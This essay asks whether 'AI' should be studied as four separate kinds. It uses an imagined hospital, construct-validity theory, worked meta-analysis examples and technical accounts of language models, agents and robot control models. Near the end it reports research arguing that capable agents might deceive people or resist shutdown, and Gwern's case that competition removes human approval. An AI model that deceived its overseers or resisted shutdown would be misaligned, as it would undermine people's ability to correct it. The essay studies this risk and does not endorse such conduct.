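# Is "AI" one thing? The case for studying predictive, generative, agentic and embodied systems separately

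## What "AI" refers to, and what researchers mean by a construct

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual name for computer systems that do things people associate with human thought, such as recognising a face, forecasting an illness, writing a letter or steering a vehicle. Researchers study these systems, companies sell them and governments regulate them, mostly under that one name. A construct is a concept that researchers define and measure so that they can compare findings across studies. Chalmers, Hunt and colleagues argue in *The Acceleration of Artificial Intelligence* that treating AI as a single construct obscures critical differences between predictive, generative, agentic and embodied systems, and limits how far theories can build on one another. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about the systems and partly on what a construct is for.

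### Four systems in one hospital

Imagine a hospital that runs four systems, all of which appear in its annual report under the heading "AI".

The oldest is a sepsis score. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to catch early. Every hour, a program reads each patient's pulse, temperature and blood results and produces a number between 0 and 100. This is a predictive system, which means that it outputs a score, class or forecast about a case, and a person or a fixed rule then acts on it. Here a nurse sees the number and decides whether to call a doctor. A low score for someone who has sepsis can delay treatment, and a high score for someone who doesn't sends the nurse to the wrong patient. The hospital can count both errors afterwards by checking who turned out to have sepsis, though only roughly, because early treatment also changes who falls ill.

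Doctors at the hospital also use a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, has built a notetaker like this into its software (Hughes, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, 2026). These systems are generative, meaning they produce new text, images, code or sound in response to a request. The glossary in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) also distinguishes producing novel content from only classifying or ranking existing content. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. An error in the draft is a false statement in fluent prose, which could be a penicillin allergy that the patient never mentioned. If the doctor misses it, the allergy stays in the record, and the next doctor, who didn't hear the consultation, avoids prescribing penicillin. Such errors are harder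 to count than missed cases of sepsis, because many different notes would have been acceptable and only someone who knows what the patient said can spot the false statement.

An agentic system pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. For example, when a doctor asks it to arrange follow-up for a patient with an abnormal kidney test, it looks up the record, orders a repeat blood test, reads the result and books a clinic appointment. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) contrasts such systems with language models that mainly assist and communicate. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in a realistic health-record environment, the tools let an agent search a patient's history and create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. *Towards autonomous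 medical artificial intelligence agents* describes an experimental agent called MIRA, which had 11 tools with more than 85,000 options between them. Its developers ran it on over 500 emergency cases inside a sealed-off virtual record system. Commercial products are also gaining the ability to act. Landi reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026) that Epic's agents can now perform tasks in other companies' applications.

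With an agent, the system itself acts, although the hospital may require a person to approve the action first. If the agent places a wrong order, a patient may have given blood before anyone notices, and the agent may base its next step on the result. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, recommends that evaluators look at the whole sequence of decisions and actions, because errors can propagate along it. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States between August and December 2025. They found, however, near-total human oversight of systems sold as agentic, and no shared understanding of what "agentic" means. Some products sold as agents may therefore do little more than draft orders for a doctor to sign, which would make them more like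 the note-drafting program.

Finally, a robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. An embodied system senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or vehicle. Its output is movement, which it carries out without a person approving it first. A nurse can retrieve insulin that the robot leaves on the wrong ward, but no one can undo a collision that knocks down a patient on crutches. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents, cites this irreversibility in rating physical systems such as autonomous vehicles and surgical robots as high risk. A delivery robot poses the same kind of risk as a surgical robot, though much less of it.

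These definitions overlap. ARC counts physical agents as agentic systems, and many agents are generative systems with tools attached. A general-purpose model, a single trained model that people can use for many different tasks, could both draft the hospital's notes and run its agent. Showing that the four systems belong to four kinds is therefore harder than describing them. A kind is a class of systems alike enough that researchers can expect findings about some members to hold for the others. It is an open question whether predictive systems, for example, are a kind in this sense, and describing one hospital can't answer it.

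### How one name came to cover them all

The name "AI" is older than any of these systems. It comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which requested support for a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The topics included how to program a computer to use language, how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts, how to measure the difficulty of a calculation, and whether creativity amounts to reasoning with some controlled randomness added. They were connected by the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Since the conjecture didn't specify how a machine would do this, the name covered both a theory of efficient calculation and a network of artificial neurons, either of which might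 help to imitate a mind.

The linguist Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the name was a marketing term from the start, meant to cover diverse problems, appeal to a funder and set the group apart from Norbert Wiener's rival research programme, cybernetics. The proposal is compatible with this reading but doesn't prove it, since a shared conjecture about the mind is a real, if loose, intellectual tie.

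Bender's account of what followed is more accurate. The technologies now called AI include programs that predict the likely shape of a protein, play chess and Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of the same face, and generate text and images. Bender adds that all of these are separate, purpose-built systems. That is too broad, because one general-purpose model can now translate a letter, write a program and describe a photograph, but it still holds for much of the list. Software that recommends films and software that predicts protein shapes have different inputs and users, and finding a fault in one tells researchers little about the other.

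Policy documents still define AI much as it was defined in 1955. In 2023 Chatham House, the London policy institute, observed that they widely characterise it as technology that can do tasks ordinarily requiring human intelligence. This definition groups systems by comparison with people rather than by technique, users or consequences. One remedy the institute listed was to ask "what type of AI?" whenever the term comes up.

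### Constructs and their validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), published in the same year as the Dartmouth proposal, explains how to tell whether a test measures what its makers think it does. It defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume to show up in their test results. Nobody can directly observe anxiety, for example, so a researcher needs evidence that a questionnaire measures anxiety rather than a related trait. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting the test as a measure of the construct.

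In their worked example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam (a correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one). A researcher who uses the test only to predict sweating needs no further evidence. But a researcher who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider that it might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose further study finds that the scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students' friends rate them, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. A theory of anxiety predicts the first two results, and the last counts against ambition. The researcher's confidence in the construct comes from all these results together.

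Cronbach and Meehl also allow a construct to start out crude. People first judged temperature by touch, then found that a column of mercury gave more regular results, and eventually had a theory that explained why. A loose concept such as "AI" is therefore acceptable in a young field, provided that measurement goes on to sharpen it. They also note that when measures of one supposed construct disagree, the pattern of correlations often suggests useful ways to divide it. On this view, researchers should base the decision to split a construct on data.

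The logic needs some adjusting for AI, which is part of people's surroundings rather than an attribute of the people themselves. But studies of AI at work rely on constructs such as "AI use" and "trust in AI", and the same test applies to them. Suppose a researcher asks the hospital's staff how often they use AI. A nurse who checks the sepsis score and a doctor who signs machine-drafted notes both answer "daily". If daily users then report more stress, the researcher can't tell from these answers whether the stress is linked to AI in general, to alarms or to paperwork.

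### One name, several things

Psychologists call this mistake the jingle fallacy. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, define it as giving measures of distinct phenomena the same label and so assuming that they are equivalent. Their example is "orderliness", a label personality researchers have given to both the statements "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything". A spontaneous person with a tidy desk would agree with only the first. The problem is common. According to *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, one database of psychological tests holds 15 different ones called "job satisfaction scale".

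The opposite mistake is the jangle fallacy, in which researchers assume that two labels refer to different things when they refer to the same thing. Wulff and Mata's example is "grit" and "conscientiousness", both of which researchers have measured with the statement "I finish whatever I begin". Splitting AI into four categories risks this mistake, because four labels would be worse for the field than one if the systems behave alike. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that organisational research has worried too much about jangle and too little about jingle, partly because standard statistical tools detect redundant labels more easily than a single label with several meanings. Hartman cites "organisational culture", which scholars have used for values, norms, symbols and perceptions of the workplace. If "AI" is a jingle, researchers could therefore miss it for a long time, even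 in fields with careful methods.

### Averages across studies

The problem with a jingle is easiest to see when researchers combine results. A pooled estimate is an average effect calculated across many studies, in which the more precise studies usually count for more. Hartman cites one from research on commitment to an employer. Across the pooled studies, emotional attachment and a sense of obligation correlate at about 0.63, while commitment based on what an employee would lose by leaving is much more weakly related to either. One label therefore covered two things that tend to rise and fall together and a third that doesn't, and researchers needed pooled data to show this.

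Suppose ten equally precise studies measure how AI affects the time that staff spend on each patient. In five of them, note-drafting programs save 6 minutes. In the other five, sepsis scores add 2 minutes because staff have to answer alarms. The pooled estimate is (5 × 6 − 5 × 2) ÷ 10, or 2 minutes saved, which is not the effect of either kind of system. The estimate also depends on which systems researchers happened to study. With eight studies of note-drafting and two of sepsis scores, it rises to 4.4 minutes, even though the systems themselves are unchanged.

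A moderator is a feature of a study or system that changes the size or direction of an effect. In the imaginary data, the kind of system is a strong moderator because it changes a saving into a loss. In real data, the experience of the staff or the design of the study might matter more, and then sorting studies by kind of system would explain little. Sorting also makes each estimate less certain, because each group contains fewer studies, and a researcher who tries enough ways of sorting will find a difference by chance.

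### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about whether AI is one thing often confuse three questions: whether the word is vague, whether the systems differ, and whether the differences matter for a given purpose. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) examine the first two carefully in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They point out two facts about the word: "AI" does not consistently refer to a single class of objects, and no one has found agreed conditions for counting as AI. They also suggest that the technologies may share no common essence, which is a claim about the systems. They stress that none of these three claims logically entails the others.

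Luccioni and LaCroix's argument is weaker where they conclude that if "AI" does not pick out a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail. That seems too quick, because whether the hospital's four systems belong together depends on what the hospital is trying to do. "Medicine" is also a vague category, since it may or may not include vitamin tablets, and aspirin, insulin and vaccines have little chemistry in common. A rule that every package must show an expiry date still works for all of them, while a single rule about dosage would be dangerous. Similarly, the hospital could sensibly keep one register of all its AI systems and name a person responsible for each, but it could not sensibly write one instruction for checking their output, because a nurse can read a score before acting on it and nobody can review a robot's turn before it happens.

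*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a related dispute between researchers who think of intelligence as one universal capacity and those who think of it as many capacities, each tied to its context. Someone could hold the first view and still want to study delivery robots separately from sepsis scores, because only the robots have to move through corridors and around patients on crutches.

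There are several possible answers to the main question. One, which responds to the complaint of Chalmers and colleagues, is to study predictive, generative, agentic and embodied systems separately. Others would keep a single category, arguing that the systems increasingly share the same underlying models and that the boundaries between them won't last. Some would sort systems by measurable properties, such as how far they can proceed without approval, or by what people use them for. Others would drop the term "AI", which Bender already declines to define, and say what the software does in each case.

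## The case for splitting AI into four kinds

Chalmers and colleagues divided AI into predictive, generative, agentic and embodied systems in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Management Studies*. They argue that treating AI as a single construct hides differences and holds back theory. They also set out an agenda for research on shifts in where agency lies, changes in how organisations structure decisions, and the normative and institutional challenges that more powerful systems bring.

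The imaginary hospital shows why someone with that agenda might want the split. A single theory of how "AI" moves decisions around an organisation would have to fit the sepsis score, the agent and the note-drafting program, even though the note-drafting program hardly moves any decisions.

Other writers make much the same complaint but draw the lines elsewhere.

### One word for bikes, trucks and rockets

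In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call AI "an umbrella term for a set of loosely related technologies". They imagine a world where the only word for cars, buses and bikes is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When rocket engineers make a breakthrough, people call their car dealer to ask when the faster models will arrive. Fraud thrives because buyers don't know what to believe.

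The analogy illustrates two mistakes. In the argument about the environment, both sides may be right, but about different things. The customers who call the dealer are worse off because they take progress in one technology as evidence of progress in another.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people make both mistakes about generative and predictive AI. They compare ChatGPT with the software banks use to assess loan applicants, and find that the two differ in how they work, who uses them for what, and how they fail. In *AI Snake Oil*, a Princeton Engineering interview about the book, Kapoor says that predictive AI rests on decades-old tools while generative AI has improved year after year. Anyone can open a chatbot and judge whether it helps, but governments and companies apply predictive tools to people who often can't refuse, as when a court decides on bail. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want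 organisations to test such tools before relying on them. They report that Epic described its sepsis predictor as roughly 83 per cent accurate. Hundreds of hospitals deployed it, most without checking it on their own patients. When one hospital system did check, years later, it found much lower accuracy.

The contrast is sharpest in how the systems fail. Suppose three defendants are the same age and have the same number of past offences and relatives with criminal records. A risk tool using only those facts will give all three the same score, even if one is remorseful, one was arrested by mistake and one still intends to carry out the crime. A better model wouldn't help, because the facts that distinguish them aren't in the data. People may also change their behaviour to get a favourable prediction. One plan would have given kidneys first to the patients predicted by software to live longest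 after a transplant. Its developers consulted patients and doctors, realised that it would reward people for letting their kidneys fail young, and dropped it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect flaws like these to last, but they attributed the faults of generative AI in 2024 to the technology's immaturity. Whether AI will get better therefore depends on which kind is meant. An official who buys a tool for predicting crime because chatbots have improved is confusing two different technologies.

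This is a good argument for separating two kinds of AI, but they don't quite match the predictive and generative kinds in the four-way scheme. The predictive AI that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise mostly forecasts what individual people will do or what will happen to them. Weather models are also predictive, but they don't face the problem of people changing their behaviour to get a better forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't always separate kinds of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they discuss AI as one general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, when considering how quickly inventions spread through an economy.

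### What 20,000 tasks can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from cases, whereas Kerry and Mishra (2025) use data in *The myth of the monolith*, a study for the Brookings Institution. They collected records from Papers with Code, a website that listed the best published results on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. The records covered over 20,000 tasks, from predicting the properties of molecules to sharpening video and generating speech in several languages, with the densest coverage after 2015. Kerry and Mishra sorted the records from the bottom up into domains, subdomains and tasks, so that the categories would reflect what researchers measure rather than a scheme a regulator had drawn up beforehand. They conclude that testing and risk assessment should vary with the system, and that national plans for AI shouldn't centre on language models.

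The data are good evidence of AI's breadth, but they can't show that it has four kinds, because anyone can divide a hierarchy at any level, from a handful of domains near the top to 20,000 kinds at the bottom. Even the total depends on what counts as a task, and perhaps on the date of the count. Robert Stojnic, one of the website's creators, put the total at over 1,000, according to Coursera, which adds that the site shut down in July 2025.

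Tasks may also be the wrong unit. A benchmark measures how well a model does something, but not what happens to the result. Two hospitals could use the same model to predict sepsis, one to alert a nurse and the other to order antibiotics automatically. Both systems would get the same benchmark score, and only the four-way scheme would separate them.

Kerry and Mishra offer a simpler division between narrow systems, which developers build for a defined set of tasks, and general-purpose or generative ones. They report that generative tools are rapidly taking over work that specialised systems used to do, such as fraud detection and medical imaging, which is a problem for any classification that relies on fixed boundaries.

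### Three kinds, or five

Schemes similar to the four-way split differ in how many kinds they include. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) has three, predictive, generative and agentic, and treats agentic systems as combining the other two with planning and the use of tools. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), has five. Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, and experts can inspect what they learned, which even experts can't do with black-box systems. General-purpose systems are a subset of the black-box ones, and agentic systems are a subset of the general-purpose ones. This typology has no embodied kind. It counts self-driving cars as agentic and lists the combination of general-purpose models with physical hardware as a development that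 may need attention later.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using logistic regression, a formula whose weights an auditor can read. A large neural network could produce the same sort of score without readable weights. Both are predictive systems in the four-way scheme, but Rystrøm and colleagues separate them because a family that wants to contest its score can examine the formula but would find very little to examine in the network.

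Their rule is to distinguish two systems only when the technical difference between them bears on a public value, such as accountability or non-discrimination. By this rule, it usually doesn't matter whether a prediction comes from a random forest or a support vector machine, two common statistical techniques. The right number of kinds therefore depends on the outcome under study. Four may suit questions about who acts in an organisation, while a tribunal hearing appeals against benefit decisions would probably prefer the five.

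### The argument as premises

The reasoning for a four-way split comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Predictive, generative, agentic and embodied systems work differently.
2. The outcomes that researchers study depend on how the systems work.
3. Therefore, a finding about "AI" may describe none of the four.

The premise that the systems work differently is the easier one to defend. A score, a paragraph, a series of actions and a movement are plainly different outputs. The underlying techniques are less distinct. Kerry and Mishra acknowledge that neural networks in most domains learn by the same basic methods, but add that most systems for autonomous driving and medical imaging use specialised models rather than general language models. Some systems span several kinds, but the premise can hold even if the boundaries are somewhat blurred.

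The premise that outcomes depend on how the systems work needs evidence, because many technical differences don't affect a given outcome. Petrol and electric cars have different engines, but a study of whether parents drive their children to school could safely pool them. Anyone who wants to split AI has to show that each outcome in question, whether trust, stress, errors or accountability, varies with the kind of system. To justify these four kinds in particular, they also have to show that systems of one kind resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The contrast between the Allegheny formula and an unreadable neural network suggests that this may not hold for some outcomes.

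*Capturing a Moving Target*, an editorial by Stollberger, Anand and Dick in the journal *Human Relations*, advises researchers against grouping different technologies together as "AI", because reviewers may then merge findings about dissimilar things. Some evidence supports this advice. In one study the editorial cites, people readily forgave the mistakes of service robots, whose bodies make them seem more human, while in another, failures by chatbots provoked negative feelings. A single theory of how people react to "AI errors" would then be wrong about at least one of the two. But the studies were done separately, one published in 2021 and the other in 2024, and the contrast might come from differences in the participants or in the mistakes the machines made. The editorial also cites work showing that the term researchers use for a system affects how complex and trustworthy people think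 it is, so part of any difference between kinds could come from their names.

Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. In 41 per cent, at least one conclusion was broader than the system under study could support, and 31 per cent used one type of system to motivate the research and then studied another. One paper, for example, tested people working with a single black-box tool and drew conclusions about "AI advice" in general. The checking was fairly strict, since a second author reviewed all 148 flagged claims, could only remove flags, and removed 20. But one overbroad claim was enough to count against a paper, and the coders had to judge whether the boundary between types mattered to each claim. The survey shows that researchers often generalise across types of system, but it doesn't measure how often those generalisations would turn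 out false.

### A result that changes sign

Suppose the disputed premise is true, and researchers are studying how AI affects employees' sense of control over their work. They express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another, so −0.2 is a small loss of control and +0.2 is a small gain. Predictive tools, which score employees' performance, have an effect of −0.2 in every study, while generative tools, which employees use for drafting, have an effect of +0.2.

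Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook that the health research network Cochrane publishes for reviewers, give the formula for a pooled estimate: multiply each study's effect by its weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight. If all studies have equal weight, only the mix matters. A reviewer who finds that 80 per cent of the studies concern predictive tools and 20 per cent generative ones calculates:

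0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (+0.2) = −0.16 + 0.04 = −0.12

Some years later generative tools have become the fashionable subject, and a second reviewer finds the opposite mix:

0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × (+0.2) = −0.04 + 0.16 = +0.12

The mix of tools changed between the two reviews, but the systems themselves and employees' reactions to them did not. Anyone who compares the reviews will still conclude that AI used to reduce employees' sense of control and now increases it, and may attribute the change to better software or to employees getting used to it. Midway between the two reviews, when the mix was even, the average effect would have been exactly zero. A reviewer could then have reported that AI makes no difference to employees' sense of control, even though every tool in the data affected it.

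A shift in the mix of AI systems is plausible. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that much of the basic literature on AI in government appeared between 2019 and 2022, when the most advanced systems were black-box models trained for one purpose. Among the papers in their sample that identified the system, 19 studied black-box systems, 11 studied general-purpose ones and none studied agentic ones. These counts don't show whether such a shift has changed the sign of any real pooled results.

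Careful reviewers look beyond the average. Many assume that the true effect varies from study to study and report a prediction interval, a range that shows how widely the effects spread. For ten of the invented studies, eight on predictive tools and two on generative ones, the formula from Deeks and colleagues gives an interval from about −0.52 to +0.28 around the average of −0.12, ignoring sampling error. Readers can usefully see from this interval that the next study might find a loss or a gain, but not why. And because the method assumes that effects follow a bell curve, the interval includes losses of 0.5, far larger than any in the example.

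### What a moderator analysis can repair

Someone who wants to keep the broad category has a good reply to all this. Record the kind of system in each study, treat it as a moderator, and the problem goes away. Reviewers can do this by subgroup analysis, in which they average each group of studies separately and test whether the averages differ, or by meta-regression, in which they predict each study's effect from its features. For the invented data the regression is:

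effect = −0.2 + 0.4 × G

where G is 0 for a predictive tool and 1 for a generative one. It gives the right answer for both kinds whatever the mix, and the reviewer can go on calling the subject "AI". On this view the mistake lay in reporting the average alone.

This repair needs many studies, however. Deeks and colleagues repeat the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each characteristic in a meta-regression, and warn that even ten will be too few when the studies are unevenly divided, as in a split of eight and two. Comparing all four kinds takes three coefficients like the 0.4 above, one for each kind other than the baseline. On a strict reading of the advice, that means at least thirty studies, including a fair number on agents and robots. Reviewers should also choose the kinds before they see the results.

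A moderator can mislead even with enough studies. In an example from Deeks and colleagues, an analysis of bone marrow transplants between siblings might link success to the donor's age, but siblings tend to be close in age, so the patient's age probably explains the link. If the predictive tools in the invented studies all monitored warehouse staff, and the generative ones all helped office workers who had volunteered to try them, the difference in outcomes might come from whether workers had a choice. No regression could separate the two explanations. A single study in which the same employees work with both kinds of tool would be much better evidence, and it would directly test whether the outcome depends on the kind of system.

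Above all, reviewers can't sort studies that don't identify the system. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 papers and found that 50 (55 per cent) gave too little information to place the system in their typology, a rate that didn't change significantly over the seven years. The four-way scheme would probably classify somewhat more papers, because a paper about a risk score is clearly about a predictive system even if it doesn't say whether the score came from a readable formula. Other papers would remain unclassifiable. For example, "chatbot" has meant both a fixed tree of scripted replies and a program that runs on a large language model, and a paper may not make clear which its participants had in mind.

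Most of what authors need to report takes little effort. Rystrøm and colleagues ask them to name the type of system and, where it matters, the exact version of the model. If they can't find out, they should describe the system's inputs and outputs, who trained it and on what data, and say what remains uncertain. To sort studies into the four kinds, a reviewer would also need to know who acts on the output and what the system may do without approval, since the same model can draft an order in one hospital and place it in another. A study that covers several kinds also has to give a separate result for each. Deeks and colleagues suggest writing to the authors for missing details, but authors who only asked employees whether they use "AI" won't have those details.

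How misleading the average is in the meantime depends on how far apart the effects are. Deeks and colleagues note that effects rarely reverse direction between subgroups, and that some may take this as a reason to prefer the overall result. The invented example does have such a reversal. If predictive tools had an effect of +0.1 and generative tools +0.3, the same change of mix would move the pooled estimate only from +0.14 to +0.26, and a reader would still get the direction right. But a subgroup in a medical review is often the same treatment at another dose or in other patients. A program that scores employees and a program that drafts their letters have less in common than two doses of a drug, so the fact that reversals are rare in medicine is weak evidence that they will be rare for AI.

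## The case for keeping one category

A reviewer who codes each study's tool as predictive or generative assumes that every tool is one or the other. That was safe when a bank's credit software could only produce scores, but it is less safe now that a company can use one general-purpose model to score job applicants, write to them, book their interviews and, after further training, control a warehouse robot. Researchers who study each kind of AI separately may miss anything these uses have in common.

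### One model, several jobs

Writing the letter is the simplest job to explain, and the others build on it. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening "Dear Ms Ahmed, thank you for", it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the letter is complete. It learned to do this in pre-training, when its developer gave it a huge amount of text and adjusted its weights, the strengths of the connections in its neural network, to improve its predictions. The developer then refined it, for example by rewarding answers that people preferred. So even a generative system works by prediction, making hundreds of predictions to write a short letter.

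A language model needs only different instructions, not further training, to score job applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) instructed 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, to act as a hiring manager. Each model read a job posting and a candidate's profile, then answered "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. The models were set to pick the most likely token every time, so the answer depended on which word a model gave the higher probability. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) instead asked for whole-number scores from 1 to 10 for competence, agency and fit, in a machine-readable format. An employer could rank applicants by those scores. The system would then be predictive by the usual definition, although it writes scores the same way it writes letters.

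In medicine, generative models make predictions in a different way. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learn from patients' records and generate possible continuations, event by event. To estimate a risk, the model simulates many futures for the same patient. If sepsis occurs in 12 of 100 simulated futures, the estimate is 12 per cent. A nurse who saw only that number couldn't tell whether it came from a generative model or an ordinary sepsis score.

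To carry out a task, the model needs tools and extra software, which developers call scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a list of tools, such as a calendar and an email program, with instructions for calling them. When a manager asks for an interview with Ms Ahmed, the model generates a line of text that names the calendar and the dates to check. The scaffolding runs this line as a command and adds the result to the text. The model then generates its next command, perhaps an invitation for ten o'clock on Tuesday, and the cycle continues until the task is done. The model only generates tokens throughout, and it becomes part of an agentic system because the scaffolding turns some of those tokens into actions.

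### From a picture to a motor command

Controlling a robot does take further training, and usually an extra component. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces commands for a robot's motors. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one that their company, Physical Intelligence, built on Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model that handles images and text. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and 860 million of them belong to a new component called the action expert. When someone tells the robot to peel vegetables, it works roughly as follows:

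1. Up to four cameras supply images of the scene, including some from the previous few seconds, and sensors report the position of the robot's joints.
2. A written prompt gives the task ("peel vegetables"), the immediate step ("pick up the peeler") and the speed and quality wanted. A second language-based model, or a person, chooses the immediate step.
3. An image generator can add a picture of what the cameras should see once the step has gone well, such as a gripper closed around the peeler. It makes a new picture when the step changes or after four seconds.
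4. The main network converts all this into numbers that represent the scene and the goal. The action expert starts from random values and refines them in five rounds into a sequence of 50 commands, each specifying where the joints or the gripper should go next.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, while a simple controller drives the motors towards each position. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a new sequence takes over after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

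The training objective is, in simplified form:

maximise the average of log p(actions | observations, prompt)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the movements a robot actually made in the training data, given its camera and sensor recordings and the prompt. Developers pre-train a language model with an objective of the same form, in which the next token replaces the actions and the text so far replaces everything after the bar. Physical Intelligence also uses the same technique, flow matching, to train both its image generator and its action expert. An embodied system can therefore be built on predictive and generative methods.

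The shared methods had practical effects. The company had data on robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but none on the reverse. When researchers asked for food to be moved from the microwave to the fridge, the generated pictures were critical to success, because the image generator had learned from the web how such a scene should look. A researcher who studied robots but ignored image generators would have trouble explaining this result.

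The model also folded shirts on a large two-armed robot for which the company had collected no laundry data, succeeding 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced operators, steering the same robot through the task for the first time, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. The model's success rates often exceed 90 per cent on tasks from the training data and fall to between 60 and 80 per cent on unfamiliar tasks or pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they can't always be sure which tasks are new to the model.

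Google divides the work differently. Its Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans a robot's task and hands the movements to a separate vision-language-action model, which developers register as a tool just as they would a web search (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Google DeepMind's summary of the model's design and limits, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), describes the planner as a version of the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash with extra training that outputs only text. The planner also classifies a task's progress into one of five bands, and is right 57.4 per cent of the time. So the same model makes predictions, generates text and directs both software and a machine. Google's terms forbid using it for safety-critical work, including in healthcare, so the imaginary hospital couldn't run its medicine robot on it.

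### What a shared model does and doesn't carry over

When the same model is used for different jobs, its faults can affect all of them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, and tested whether language models acting as recruiters preferred résumés they had generated themselves to equivalent ones by people or other models. It found that this preference can distort the evaluation of candidates, so an applicant might gain an advantage by happening to use the same model as the employer. A study of only predictive or only generative systems would have missed this.

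But uses of the same model can have very different consequences. The model that writes a harmless clumsy sentence in a letter to Ms Ahmed might also lose her the job by giving her an undeserved score of 3 for competence. Not all AI runs on general-purpose models, either. Although generative models are taking over some specialised work, such as classification in customer service chatbots, Kerry and Mishra also point to development in the opposite direction, such as Google DeepMind's specialised weather forecasting system, GraphCast. Convergence is a good reason to study general-purpose models together, but a much weaker reason to include GraphCast with them.

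### Why tools may turn into agents

The distinctions between these kinds of AI might also not last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that competition will favour systems that act over systems that only advise. He wrote in response to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that even very capable AI could remain a tool. In Karnofsky's account, a tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and shows the result to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation but carries out the action itself. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user.

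Part of Gwern's case is economic. People don't want excellent directions, they want to arrive. A person who has to approve each action also slows the process down, and the delay matters more as the software gets faster. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, which gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a process:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the original time that the person takes and s is how many times faster the software becomes. If h is 0.5, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. An organisation that removes the person escapes this limit. The person may also come to contribute little. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, in Gwern's account, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

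Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. It can also just answer the question without acting, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. Gwern adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. That condition matters in a hospital, which can't let a system learn this by experimenting on patients.

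There is some evidence of pressure to turn AI tools into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that developers are building agents because their users want them, and Epic has been giving its health record software the ability to act. But Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption in places. This is consistent with Aránguiz Dias and colleagues' finding that humans oversee nearly all AI use in American healthcare, even when the systems are sold as agents.

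If Gwern is right, product labels will go out of date, and a finding about this year's note-drafting program may not hold for next year's version, which also places the orders. That counts against a fixed classification of products, but it doesn't show that tools and agents are alike, because the argument depends on a difference between them. If agents outcompete tools because they don't wait for a person, researchers have good reason to record whether a system waits for a person before acting.

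### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to keep prediction and agency separate. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that very capable agents might deceive people or resist being switched off, because doing so would help them reach almost any goal. They propose "Scientist AI", which would have no goals. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for scientific research, work on safer AI, or as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks it if the risk is too high.

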